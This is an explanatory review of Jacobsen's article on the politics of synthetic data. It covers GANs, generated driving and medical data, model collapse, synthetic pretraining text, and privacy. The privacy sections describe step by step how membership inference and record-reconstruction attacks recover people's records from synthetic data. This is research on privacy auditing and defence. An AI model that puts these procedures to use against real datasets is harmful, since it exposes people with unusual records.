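# Benjamin Jacobsen's "Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data"

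## The article and what it means by synthetic data

Benjamin Jacobsen's *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data* is an article about what happens when engineers train machine-learning systems on artificial data. It appeared on 17 January 2023 in *Big Data & Society*, a journal for social research on data and computing. Jacobsen, a sociologist now at the University of York, wrote it in the Department of Geography at Durham University with funding from ALGOSOC, a European Research Council grant.

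A machine-learning model learns to recognise a face or a tumour from examples, called its training data, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Critical data studies, the social research on how people make and use data and whom the data serve or harm, has long concentrated on these examples. Scholars have found racial and gender bias in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and in datasets for policing, and they have asked for data that better reflect the people a model will affect. Synthetic data come from a model, a simulation or some other procedure, and record no real person, object or event. Jacobsen asks what becomes of the complaint that training data misrepresent the world if the data need not come from the world. The existing uses of synthetic data he lists include facial recognition, immigration, self-driving cars, fraud detection and medical imaging.

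### How a GAN makes a face

Jacobsen explains the generative adversarial network (GAN) at more length than any other technique. A GAN is a kind of generative model, which learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces new examples like them. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which sets two neural networks against each other.

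Training starts from noise. The computer draws a list of random numbers, *z*, and one network, the generator *G*, turns the list into an image, *G(z)*. At first the image looks like nothing at all. The other network, the discriminator *D*, receives both generated images and real photographs, and gives each a score between 0 and 1: its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The training procedure then corrects both networks. It adjusts the discriminator so that photographs score higher and generated images lower. It traces the score of each generated image back through the networks and adjusts the generator so that its next images will score higher. Then it draws fresh noise and repeats the cycle. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. In symbols, the contest is

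min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D(x)*] + E[log(1 − *D(G(z))*)]

where *x* is a real example and E means an average. The first term is largest when real examples score close to 1, and the second when generated ones score close to 0, so correcting the discriminator means pushing the sum up. The generator affects only the second term. Correcting it means pushing that term down, which happens when its images score as if they were real. For any fixed generator, the best possible score for an image is the probability of that image among real data, divided by the sum of its probabilities among real and generated data. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, every score is therefore 1/2. The sum then equals −log 4, and no generator can push it lower against the best discriminator.

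That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, if the generator trains too long without matching updates to the discriminator, it can turn many different lists of noise into the same image and lose its variety. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "the Helvetica scenario", and it matters for any claim that GANs can supply variety on demand. The generator also never receives a photograph, and learns about faces only through the scores of a discriminator that trained on photographs.

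Jacobsen opens with a system of this family, ConfigNet, which researchers at Microsoft built to produce realistic faces with adjustable features. Kowalski, Garbin and colleagues (2020), in *CONFIG*, trained it on 60,000 photographs of real people and 30,000 computer-graphics faces. The graphics faces came from a method that Baltrušaitis, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *A high fidelity synthetic face framework for computer vision*, had developed as a source of training data. These faces supplied perfect labels, which the photographs lacked, because a graphics program draws each face from known settings for expression, hair, lighting and so on. ConfigNet converts both photographs and graphics settings into the same kind of code, made up of 145 numbers in 12 groups that cover different aspects of the face. Changing one group alters the lighting, for example, and leaves the rest roughly alone.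 The researchers could produce a child with a full beard, a combination absent from their photographs.

Jacobsen quotes the researchers' phrase "full control over these outputs", but their own tests showed less than full control. When they switched an attribute on, an automatic detector gave it an average score of 0.54, where 1 would be ideal; with the opposite setting, the average was 0.04. Bias in the detector's training data may explain part of the shortfall, and human raters scored the control higher for nearly every attribute. But ConfigNet had no separate setting for glasses, because the graphics faces wore none, and changing the skin texture could change the style of a person's glasses.

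Jacobsen presents ConfigNet as a way to make training data for facial recognition, whereas Kowalski and colleagues propose using it to enrich existing datasets and animate characters, and hope eventually to replace traditional rendering. The link to facial recognition is plausible, but it is mostly Jacobsen's. He also describes synthetic data as not extracted from a real-world context. This is true of each finished face, but the photographs used to train ConfigNet came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection that its makers took from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website", as they write in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018).

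### How practice has moved since

GANs no longer dominate the field as they did when Jacobsen was writing. Microsoft's face researchers turned to using only computer graphics. In *Fake It till You Make It*, Wood and colleagues (2021) combined a 3D face model with a library of hand-made assets. They reported that systems trained on the images were as accurate as those trained on real data at locating facial landmarks and dividing a face into its parts. In *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole people, training models entirely on synthetic images to estimate depth and separate a person from the background. Identifying people by their faces has proved harder. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025) compared data from GANs, 3D graphics and diffusion models, which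 start with noise and remove it in small steps. Diffusion models have made progress recently, but the study still found a gap between synthetic and real data.

The largest change concerns text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data "a standard component" in training large language models. They had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials and lists of questions, and released 486 billion tokens of this text (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing training data for Arcee's Trinity models, most of them by rephrasing web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models that were trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens of it, and performed competitively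 with open models of similar size. That text was also derived from recorded data, in this case 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Much synthetic data is therefore reworked recorded data, and how much of the original remains varies.

*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers do with such data day to day. Between May and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. They found generated data at nearly every stage of development. Practitioners used one model to write training examples for another, to invent test cases, to play the part of a user, and to grade the answers. Several did not at first think of the grades as synthetic data, or as data at all. Jacobsen's article deals only with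 training. This study extends the subject to testing, where a generated dataset can now determine whether a model passes.

People gave mostly practical reasons for using generated data. It cost less, arrived sooner and avoided lengthy procedures for securing rights. One practitioner compared automated attacks on a model with hired security experts, who could spend forty-five minutes producing a single sample. Another praised having "full control of what you're generating". But a team that wanted prompts reflecting many social identities found that all the responses were about tacos, because one example in the instructions mentioned Mexican food and overrode the rest. Some said that data meant to represent a marginalised group came out as "a caricature of that group".

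Most practitioners checked the data only by scrolling through samples and asking whether they made sense. One team relied on the generating model's confidence in its own output, though it knew this was circular. Deadlines made validation and documentation lower priorities. The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Nearly all the practitioners worked with text, all were based in the United States, and the interviewers worked at a large technology company. Kapania and colleagues do not treat synthetic data as bad in itself, since many safety tests would not happen without it.

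### One definition, several kinds of data

Jacobsen defines synthetic data broadly, as data generated by algorithms and for algorithms. Dietmar Offenhuber, a professor of art and design at Northeastern University, thinks statements this general are risky. In his conference talk *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025), he calls the concept an umbrella term and distinguishes four kinds of data it covers. Jacobsen's examples fit these kinds roughly as follows.

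| Kind | What it is | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Idealised datasets and simulations that serve as benchmarks, for instance in physics | None |
| Obfuscated | Real records that someone has blurred to protect privacy, as in a census | None in pure form |
| Mimicry | New records that copy the known patterns of one or more real datasets | ConfigNet's faces; liver scans from a GAN; fingerprints and faces that the security firm Idemia generates from a real database |
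| Generated training data | Invented examples with no real dataset behind them, whose only job is to improve learning | Perhaps the made-to-order faces of the firm Datagen |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. The London firm Hazy sells artificial bank transactions that mimic real ones, but it also says they offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that belongs with obfuscation. The collisions researchers synthesised for a self-driving car depart from recorded driving, but their only purpose is to improve learning. Most of the article's evidence, though, concerns mimicry.

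Jacobsen's definition is both too broad and too narrow. It groups imitation bank records with simulated car crashes, although a bank worries about exposing its customers and a car maker about missing rare events. Where he specifies that a machine-learning algorithm generates the data, he excludes Microsoft's later rendered faces, which come from a graphics program. A claim that holds for a face built from 3D parts may not hold for one generated by a GAN trained on photographs, so each part of his argument needs testing against the kind of data it is about.

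### The thesis and how Jacobsen supports it

The argument has two themes, variability and risk. Variability is Jacobsen's word for the range of cases, including rare ones, that a model is exposed to in training. Synthetic data promise a nearly limitless supply of variability, which would make models able to withstand shocks. He argues that they also promise to place algorithms beyond risk altogether. He draws on the French theorist François Ewald, who wrote that "Nothing is a risk in itself", meaning that what people count as a risk depends on how they analyse danger. Jacobsen therefore calls synthetic data a technology of risk, a technique that shapes what counts as a risk.

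He describes three mechanisms by which this happens:

- Generated variety appears to remove the danger of bias, because a developer can add whatever faces or cases the dataset lacked.
- A face or fingerprint that belongs to nobody appears to put nobody at risk.
- Harm comes to look like a problem of the training dataset, so that replacing the dataset seems to cure the algorithm.

Jacobsen argues instead that risk is a permanent condition of machine learning, whatever the data. He considers the promise of synthetic data political because it can remove the basis for critics' objections to AI. For example, if people object that a system was built without faces like theirs, the developer may reply that it has since generated some.

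Jacobsen's method is a close reading of computer-science papers, the websites of companies that sell synthetic data, a published interview with a manager at Idemia and a conference talk by the founder of a self-driving firm. He conducted no interviews and measured nothing, and he writes that he does not aim at a systematic overview of the companies. This evidence suits a claim about how sellers frame risk, but a handful of websites cannot show how widespread the framing is or whether the people who build models believe it. The practitioners who spoke to Kapania and colleagues shared much of the optimism about control and compliance, but they also admitted to limitations that are absent from the companies' slogans.

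### The article's standing

In 2023 Jacobsen wrote that the effects of synthetic data on machine learning remained "virtually unresearched in the social sciences". This was slightly overstated, because James Steinhoff had already examined the economics of synthetic data in *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (2024). The 2024 date is that of the journal issue, and Offenhuber cites the article as a 2022 work. Steinhoff treats synthetic data as a way for companies to meet their need for data while surveillance faces public and regulatory resistance.

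More research soon filled the gap. *Big Data & Society* later published *Generating reality and silencing debate* (2024), on the shift from collecting data to generating them, and Ravn wrote of "burgeoning research" in *The fabrication of synthetic data promises* (2025). Jacobsen published further articles in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, a two-day panel at the conference of EASST, the European association for social studies of science and technology, discussed synthetic data and representation. Its convenors, Högberg, Canali and Lee, cite the 2023 article among the emerging discussions they want to extend. One group of speakers did not share the article's sense of rupture. Drawing on fieldwork among computational biologists, they argued that synthetic data bring no radical break in scientific representation, and that the changing standards for validating knowledge deserve scrutiny instead.

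Jacobsen now has funding for the fieldwork that the article lacked. SYNDATA, the project he leads at York, began in January 2026 under a European Research Council Starting Grant, which can run for up to five years. The University of York's *New project to investigate societal consequences of using synthetic data* (2025) announces archival research, fieldwork and case studies. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists the case studies as biometrics, including facial recognition, and the detection of weapons ammunition.

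## Generated rare cases: does variety make models more robust?

Jacobsen takes the idea of resilience, the capacity to absorb a violent shock and carry on, from Orit Halpern, a scholar of digital culture who has traced it through psychology, economics and computer science. Halpern connects it to machine learning through the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt modelled on the brain in the late 1950s. A network built like a brain has the same problem of absorbing change without breaking down. With Johannes Bruder, Halpern has also argued that engineers learned to use damage, for instance by pruning connections to keep a network healthy. Jacobsen extends the argument from damage to exposure, so that a model trained on many unusual cases should be more stable under unusual conditions in the world.

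Jacobsen's example is the spring of 2020. He relies on an *MIT Technology Review* report, excerpted by the Benton Institute as *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. According to the report, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of the same report, describes what went wrong. Amazon's recommender normally favours goods the company can ship itself, but it seemed to promote sellers who did their own shipping when Amazon's warehouses were under strain. At Featurespace, a fraud-detection firm, sudden demand for power tools and gardening supplies was the kind of spike that used to trigger alerts. In *Fried Circuits*, Robitzki quotes Rajeev Sharma of the technology company Pactera Edge calling the pandemic "a perfect trigger to build better machine-learning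 models". Sharma also wanted models to train on other freak events, such as the Great Depression and the crashes of 1987 and 2008.

Jacobsen derives from this the logic he attributes to technology companies, "If it cannot be found, it can be generated". The pandemic example does not support this logic, because every event on Sharma's list is on record, so nobody needs to synthesise it, and Featurespace coped by revising its models after behaviour had changed. Jacobsen also writes that resilience is more about adapting than anticipating. But anyone who generates a rare case has anticipated it, and a trained model does not adapt until somebody retrains it. Better evidence for the logic comes from Paul Newman, founder of the self-driving firm Oxbotica, who told a conference in 2021, "We don't want to wait to see the 'odd'".

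Jacobsen explains in a note that he wants to know what claims that data distributions capture reality "do and make possible". He thinks people should distrust such claims, but he deliberately does not ask whether the logic is sound. He borrows this approach from Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who studied how people justify what they do. Seeing the world as a spread of probabilities, with gaps that a generator can fill, gives companies a reason to keep collecting and generating data, whether or not that picture is right.

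That is a fair thing to study, since a false belief can still attract investors and reassure regulators. But what a promise of robustness makes possible also depends on whether it is true. The public gets a safer car if generated collisions teach it to avoid real ones, and otherwise gets a dangerous car that people have been assured is safe. The two engineering papers at the centre of Jacobsen's argument contain enough detail to check the promise.

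### Collisions made by rule

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tried to teach a car to drive by copying human drivers. Their network received a map of the scene from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and predicted the next points on the car's path. They had about 60 days of driving data, which they put at 30 million examples in one part of the paper and 26 million in another. This wasn't enough to keep the car from getting stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street, or hitting it. Small errors carried the car into positions that the human drivers had never been in, so no example showed how to get back.

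The researchers made the missing examples by altering recorded ones. They kept the start and end of a stretch of real driving, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the result. They threw out paths that curved too sharply to be practical, but kept those that ran into other vehicles or off the road. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one.

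A few lines of geometry produced the accidents in *ChauffeurNet*, with no learned model involved. Jacobsen discusses the paper straight after a passage on what GANs can generate, so a reader could easily conclude that a learned model had invented them. He also describes them as worst-case scenarios, an understandable reading of *ChauffeurNet*'s subtitle, though the typical case is a car slightly out of place.

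Exposure to collisions also did not teach the car to avoid them. Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the system in 20 simulated encounters with a parked car. The version that copied human driving hit the car about half the time, as did the version also trained on the altered paths. This makes sense, because a network that learns by imitation will imitate a collision too. To bring the collision rate down to 10%, the researchers had to add penalties for overlapping another object or leaving the road, and switch off the imitation for a random half of the examples.

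Training on altered paths helped in the situations those paths depicted. When the car started off-centre on a curve, it never recovered with plain imitation, recovered in half the cases after training on altered paths, and recovered every time with the two fullest versions. A standard test on recorded driving would have missed this improvement, because there the plain version predicted the human's path more accurately than the best version did, although it drove far worse. Even the best version sometimes became too aggressive in novel and rare situations, for example when it tried to overtake a slow vehicle.

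### 182 liver lesions

Jacobsen's medical example does use a GAN. *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues, 2018) used scans of 182 liver lesions from one Israeli hospital: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 hemangiomas. Cysts and hemangiomas are benign, whereas metastases are cancer that has spread from elsewhere. The researchers split the lesions into three groups, trained a network on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until each group had been the test set once.

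Jacobsen reports that accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.7% when the researchers added synthetic lesions. The researchers' abstract gives the same figures as sensitivity, the share of lesions of a given type that the network identifies. "Accuracy" is also correct here, because averaging the sensitivities of the three types, weighted by the number of lesions of each type, gives the share of all lesions classified correctly. That share rose from 143 of 182 to 156 of 182.

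The network that scored 78.6% had trained on thousands of rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies of the scans, so Jacobsen is wrong to write that the result came from "real liver lesion data only". With only the original images, the accuracy was 57%. The altered copies therefore added about 22 percentage points, and the GAN about 7 more.

Those 7 points represent 13 more lesions classified correctly, including eight metastases that the network had previously missed, which would matter to a patient. But the result is fragile. Frid-Adar and colleagues tried six quantities of synthetic images and reported the one that scored best on the test lesions, which probably overstates the gain. A second GAN design reached only 81.3%.

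Two radiologists trying to tell real lesions from synthetic ones were right 62.5% and 58.6% of the time. Since 182 of the 302 images were real, calling every image real would have been right 60% of the time. The synthetic lesions evidently looked convincing, but the GAN had trained on the same scans, and a convincing image doesn't necessarily show a new kind of case. The GAN may have filled in plausible shapes between the lesions in those scans, which can help a network distinguish two types of lesion, but it had no way of learning about a type the hospital had never scanned.

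### Variety without realism

Engineers also argue that synthetic data can be useful without looking real. If every cup in a set of training images is white, a model may learn that cups are white. If someone makes the cups purple, striped and transparent, colour no longer helps identify them, and the model has to rely on shape. It gets better at finding cups even though the images are less realistic. Offenhuber quotes Josh Tobin and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that with enough variety in a simulator, the real world may appear to a model "as just another variation".

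Offenhuber contrasts this with the principle of "garbage in, garbage out", which many critics of AI share. Critics of biased data want a dataset's proportions to match the population's, while engineers who randomise their data want to cover every possibility, however rare, regardless of proportion. Microsoft's rendered faces, which have random features and lighting, may not match any real population, and Microsoft did not intend them to.

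He concludes that the quality of synthetic data depends on what the data do, and no longer on what they represent. One can check recorded data by tracing them back to their source, but to check synthetic data one has to train a model on them and see how it performs. *ChauffeurNet* fits this well, because the worth of its altered paths showed only when the car drove, not in how closely they resembled human driving.

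Under this argument, the test data still has to represent reality. The liver network was scored on real scans, with diagnoses that doctors had confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. Offenhuber grants that the trained model, rather than the data, is now expected to correspond with reality, and adds that a model's behaviour on outliers is hard to test. This is a serious difficulty for rare cases, because if real examples are too scarce to train on, they are usually too scarce to test on. A developer can generate test cases as well, but whatever the generator leaves out will then be missing from both the training and the test.

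### How rare cases disappear

Generators often leave out rare cases. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied successive generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. They call the resulting decline model collapse. Early on, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its improbable events. Later it converges on a narrow distribution that hardly resembles the original data.

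A small example shows why. Take 100 samples from a normal distribution with variance σ², and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean:

s² = (1/100) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this comes out a little low on average:

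E[s²] = (1 − 1/100) σ² = 0.99 σ²

Each time we discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and fit again, the expected variance falls by another 1%. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ σ², or about 37% of the original.

Rare cases decline much more than the variance does. In the original distribution, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, values that extreme occur about once in 1.4 million draws. A typical run keeps even less, about 13% of the original variance, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average.

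Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The errors multiply from round to round, so equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value.

The loss is more abrupt with separate categories. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2, then reweighting the die to match those rolls, so that it never shows a 2. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and if it is absent, a generator that copies those samples faithfully will give it a probability of zero.

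Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, by fine-tuning each generation on text from the previous one. Performance declined over the generations, though the models still learned part of the task. Most of the text became more predictable, but later models also produced some sequences that the original model would never have written. These sequences were accumulated errors that might look like variety, so unusual outputs are not reliable evidence of robustness.

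### Keeping the real data

In the worked example, each round discards the data that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people rarely do this. Old text stays on the web and new text joins it. They trained successive language models on short children's stories, either replacing the stories with generated ones each time or adding the generated ones to the pile. Replacement made the models steadily worse. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment concerned keeping the original data, whoever wrote them.)

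They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², because the new data are a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only generated data, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, because round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*.

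Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces is less reassuring about rare cases. Accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but error still rose. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, while smaller details such as glasses and accessories seemed to vanish. They count collapse as avoided when error stays bounded, but a model can meet that standard and still lose the rare cases that a developer wanted more of.

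Much of the dispute depends on how collapse is defined. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, from any increase in error to "coverage collapse", in which a model handles common cases but fails on rare ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites proofs that mixing in real data reduces collapse for many classes of model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a small, fixed share of real data each round may not be enough.

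### Synthetic text in language models

Developers of language models now use huge amounts of synthetic text, and their models have not collapsed. Most developers generate the text once, with a separate model, and mix it with recorded text. How they generate it matters. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes between text that a model writes from scratch and text that it rephrases from an existing source.

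In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare rephrased web pages with textbooks that a model wrote from scratch. Rephrased pages on their own were no better than ordinary web pages. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbooks on their own did notably worse. They overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens when they made up one-third of the mixture, but stayed behind it when they made up two-thirds.

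Part of the benefit may come from cleaning, since Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline. But Niklaus and colleagues also found a benefit over curated text. In their tests, the best web dataset averaged 13.77 across 12 benchmarks, while an even mixture of web pages and the same kind of pages rewritten as maths problems averaged 15.31.

Other recent results vary more:

- *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts the best synthetic share at about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. Kang and colleagues had found larger models less tolerant of synthetic text.
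- In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), runs on real, synthetic and mixed text had almost identical average scores of 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439. The developers chose the real text because it did best on knowledge and mathematics.
- *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a test with little real text available. Synthetic text from a good generator helped, and text from a poor one made the model worse.

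These experiments show that synthetic text doesn't always ruin a model. They provide much less evidence about rare cases, because they mostly report average error or average benchmark scores, and a model can improve on average while forgetting unusual things. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that performance on rare entities is one of the first things to deteriorate when models are repeatedly trained on synthetic data. Kang and colleagues studied only one round, and even then they found that the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text.

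Kang and colleagues got no better results from a generator with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that for a small model, a generator with 1 billion parameters beat one with 27 billion. Rephrasing probably helps by putting what is already on the page into a form that is easier to learn. If it helped by adding facts from the generator, larger generators would probably do better. Making text easier to learn from is useful, but it is different from supplying cases that nobody has recorded.

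### Where a new case can come from

Jacobsen writes that synthetic data promise to fill out the tails of a distribution "even if these tails do not exist" in any dataset. Their ability to do this depends on where the information comes from. A generator that learns only from a dataset has no information about the world beyond that dataset and the assumptions of its designers. It can usefully recombine what it has, as when ConfigNet made a new picture of a child with a full beard from familiar parts. But it cannot determine how often such a combination occurs, or whether a lesion it has drawn could exist in a body.

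Rules can add information that the data lack. Bansal and colleagues knew how a car moves and that it should not hit things, and they wrote both into the training. A simulator can add more, because it can compute the consequences of thousands of situations that nobody has driven through, but it will repeat any mistake in its physics. Checking also adds information, because the researchers used knowledge that the random shifts did not contain when they discarded paths too sharp to be practical. But a check can only choose among the cases a generator produces, so it will not show that something is missing.

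In each of these cases, somebody already understands the rare event well enough to describe it, or at least the process that produces it. This is true of a car slightly out of its lane, but it wasn't true of how people shopped in early 2020. To generate that data in advance, an engineer would have had to predict the demand for toilet paper, and then the demand for puzzles and gym equipment that a marketing executive in Robitzki's article recalls from the following week.

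## No real data, no real risk: the argument about privacy

Companies that sell synthetic data promise safety as well as variety. Jacobsen quotes Hazy, which wrote that "with no real data there is no real risk". The Swedish firm Syndata offered "Solving real data problems without real data risks", and the London firm Synthesized advertised "10× the performance, 0 risks".

Jacobsen interprets these slogans using Ewald's work on insurance. Houses burn whether or not anyone insures them, but when an insurer counts the fires in a city and puts a price on them, fire becomes a risk that people can share and trade. Ewald calls this "a way of breaking down, rearranging, ordering certain elements of reality". Jacobsen contrasts it with *Risk Society*, which the sociologist Ulrich Beck published after the Chernobyl disaster. Beck was concerned with dangers that people create and can no longer control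 or even perceive, such as toxins in food. Jacobsen thinks this leaves out how something comes to count as a risk, which depends on the tools people use to analyse it. If people locate the danger of an algorithm in its use of real data, their analysis omits what the algorithm later does to people.

There is some tension in this argument between Ewald's claim that "there is no risk in reality" and Jacobsen's conclusion that risk is an unavoidable condition of machine learning. These claims are compatible only if Jacobsen means that harm remains possible whatever people choose to count as a risk. That possibility can be measured, at least for privacy.

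Jacobsen accepts that the slogans are promotion, but treats them as signs of a wider way of thinking. The Hazy passage is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Hazy also promises differential privacy there, which would be unnecessary if the absence of real data removed all risk. For *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) checked the public claims of twelve providers and found that eleven claimed to comply with privacy laws, while five did not offer differential privacy. (Ganev works at SAS, which bought Hazy in 2024.) These findings suggest that overpromising is common, though they don't show whether customers believe the promises.

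### Faces that belong to nobody

Jacobsen's main example for privacy is an interview with Stephane Gentric, a research manager at Idemia. Gentric said the firm gets training data from clients, from employees who volunteer their biometrics, and from a GAN. The GAN's faces and fingerprints "do not belong to anyone" and are "completely fictional". Jacobsen calls this an idea of risk as belongingness, in which data are dangerous only if they belong to somebody. He objects that Idemia uses the fictional faces to build systems that identify real people.

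Jacobsen also thinks the privacy argument rests on a "brittle balancing act". Synthetic data have to resemble real data closely enough to be useful, but not so closely that they reproduce a real person's data. The kind of resemblance needed varies. Synthetic faces need to look realistic, while synthetic card payments need the statistical patterns of real ones so that a model can learn to spot fraud.

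Since Idemia's GAN learned from a database of real people, whether its output reveals anything about them is a question for experiment.

### Finding out who was in the data

One common test is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the original dataset. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else, because being in a dataset of cancer patients reveals that someone has cancer. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, designed an attack that needs only the published synthetic data and some background knowledge. The attacker knows the target's record and the method that produced the data, and has a separate set of records from similar people. The attack works as follows:

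1. Draw several training sets from the separate records, train a generator on each, and produce synthetic datasets. Label these "target absent".
2. Add the target's record to the same training sets and repeat the process. Label the results "target present".
3. Summarise every synthetic dataset with a few statistics, such as averages, counts or correlations, and train a classifier to tell the two labels apart.
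4. Apply the classifier to the dataset that was actually published.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "present" when the target was in the data, minus the probability of answering "present" when the target was not. Stadler and colleagues subtract this advantage from 1 to get the privacy gain. A gain of 1 means the synthetic data did not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means the synthetic data were as revealing as the original records.

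Stadler and colleagues tried the attack on census data and on records of hospital patients in Texas, with 1,000 records in each dataset and three kinds of generator. Five randomly chosen people in each dataset had a privacy gain close to 1. Five people with unusual records, such as very high hospital charges, had much lower gains. Four of the five unusual patients had an average gain below 0.8 with every generator, and for one of them the gain from a GAN was below 0.005. Stadler and colleagues picked these people because they expected them to be vulnerable, so the results show that synthetic data can expose someone almost completely, but not how many people are that exposed.

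Older methods of anonymisation were not reliably better. Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with a procedure that NHS England had described, which removes rare values and groups similar ones. Three of the five unusual patients were safer with synthetic data. A fourth was less safe, because the older procedure would have removed that patient's record.

The two promises that Jacobsen examines, variety and privacy, conflict over rare cases. Developers want synthetic data to preserve or multiply these cases, but people with rare records are the easiest to identify. A generator that omits their records protects their privacy but makes the data less varied.

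### Why distance is a poor measure

Many companies check privacy by measuring how close synthetic records are to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe three common checks: the share of exact copies, the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, and the ratio between that distance and the distance to the second closest. The company makes the same measurements on real records kept out of training. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than those held-out records are.

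This test expresses Jacobsen's balancing act as a number, but a dataset can easily pass it without protecting privacy. A "synthetic" dataset that copied all the held-out people exactly would pass. So would one that contained slightly altered copies of every unusual person in the training data, as long as it also contained a huge number of harmless records to shift the statistics.

The checks can also leak information. Suppose an attacker generates a dataset and asks the provider's software how many records are exact copies. The attacker then adds a particular person's record and asks again. If the number goes up, that person was in the training data. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's tests, this took two queries and less than a second, and worked every time. In a longer attack, they changed records one value at a time and tracked the distances, which let them reconstruct between 78% and 100% of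 the unusual records, depending on the dataset and generator.

These attacks need access to both the generator and the privacy scores. Some companies offer their customers this access, but someone who only downloads a published file could not carry out the attacks.

### Generated text and medical images

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied what generated text reveals about the text used to train a model. They prepared 1,000 test passages, inserted about half of them 12 times each into a collection of film reviews or news articles, and trained the language model Mistral-7B on the result. An attacker who saw only the text the model generated then had to work out which passages had been inserted.

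They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random inserted passage above a random one that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The best attack reached 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker with access to the model itself scored between 0.91 and 0.999, so releasing only the text provides some protection. The model rarely repeated long stretches of a passage, but slight changes in how often certain pairs of words occurred together revealed which passages had been inserted.

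Unlike the unusual patients, unusual passages were harder to detect in this experiment. The model memorised strange strings of words but seldom produced anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. Most real documents do not appear 12 times in a dataset, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to the risk for a typical writer.

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, measured leaks of information that people had written or that a dataset's makers had invented to resemble personal details. They split each dataset at random and gave one half to a text generator. They then searched the generated text for details that belonged to only one record. They call matches with the other half phantoms. The generator never received that half, so these matches must be coincidences or come from something the model had already learned.

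Amin and colleagues asked a Gemini model to rewrite records, leaving out personal information and copying no sentences. In one dataset they still found 121 matching personal details, 116 of them from the half that the model had rewritten. In a set of financial documents, 17 matches came from the rewritten half and 14 from the other, which is no evidence of a leak. Counting only the matches would have overstated the danger in the second case.

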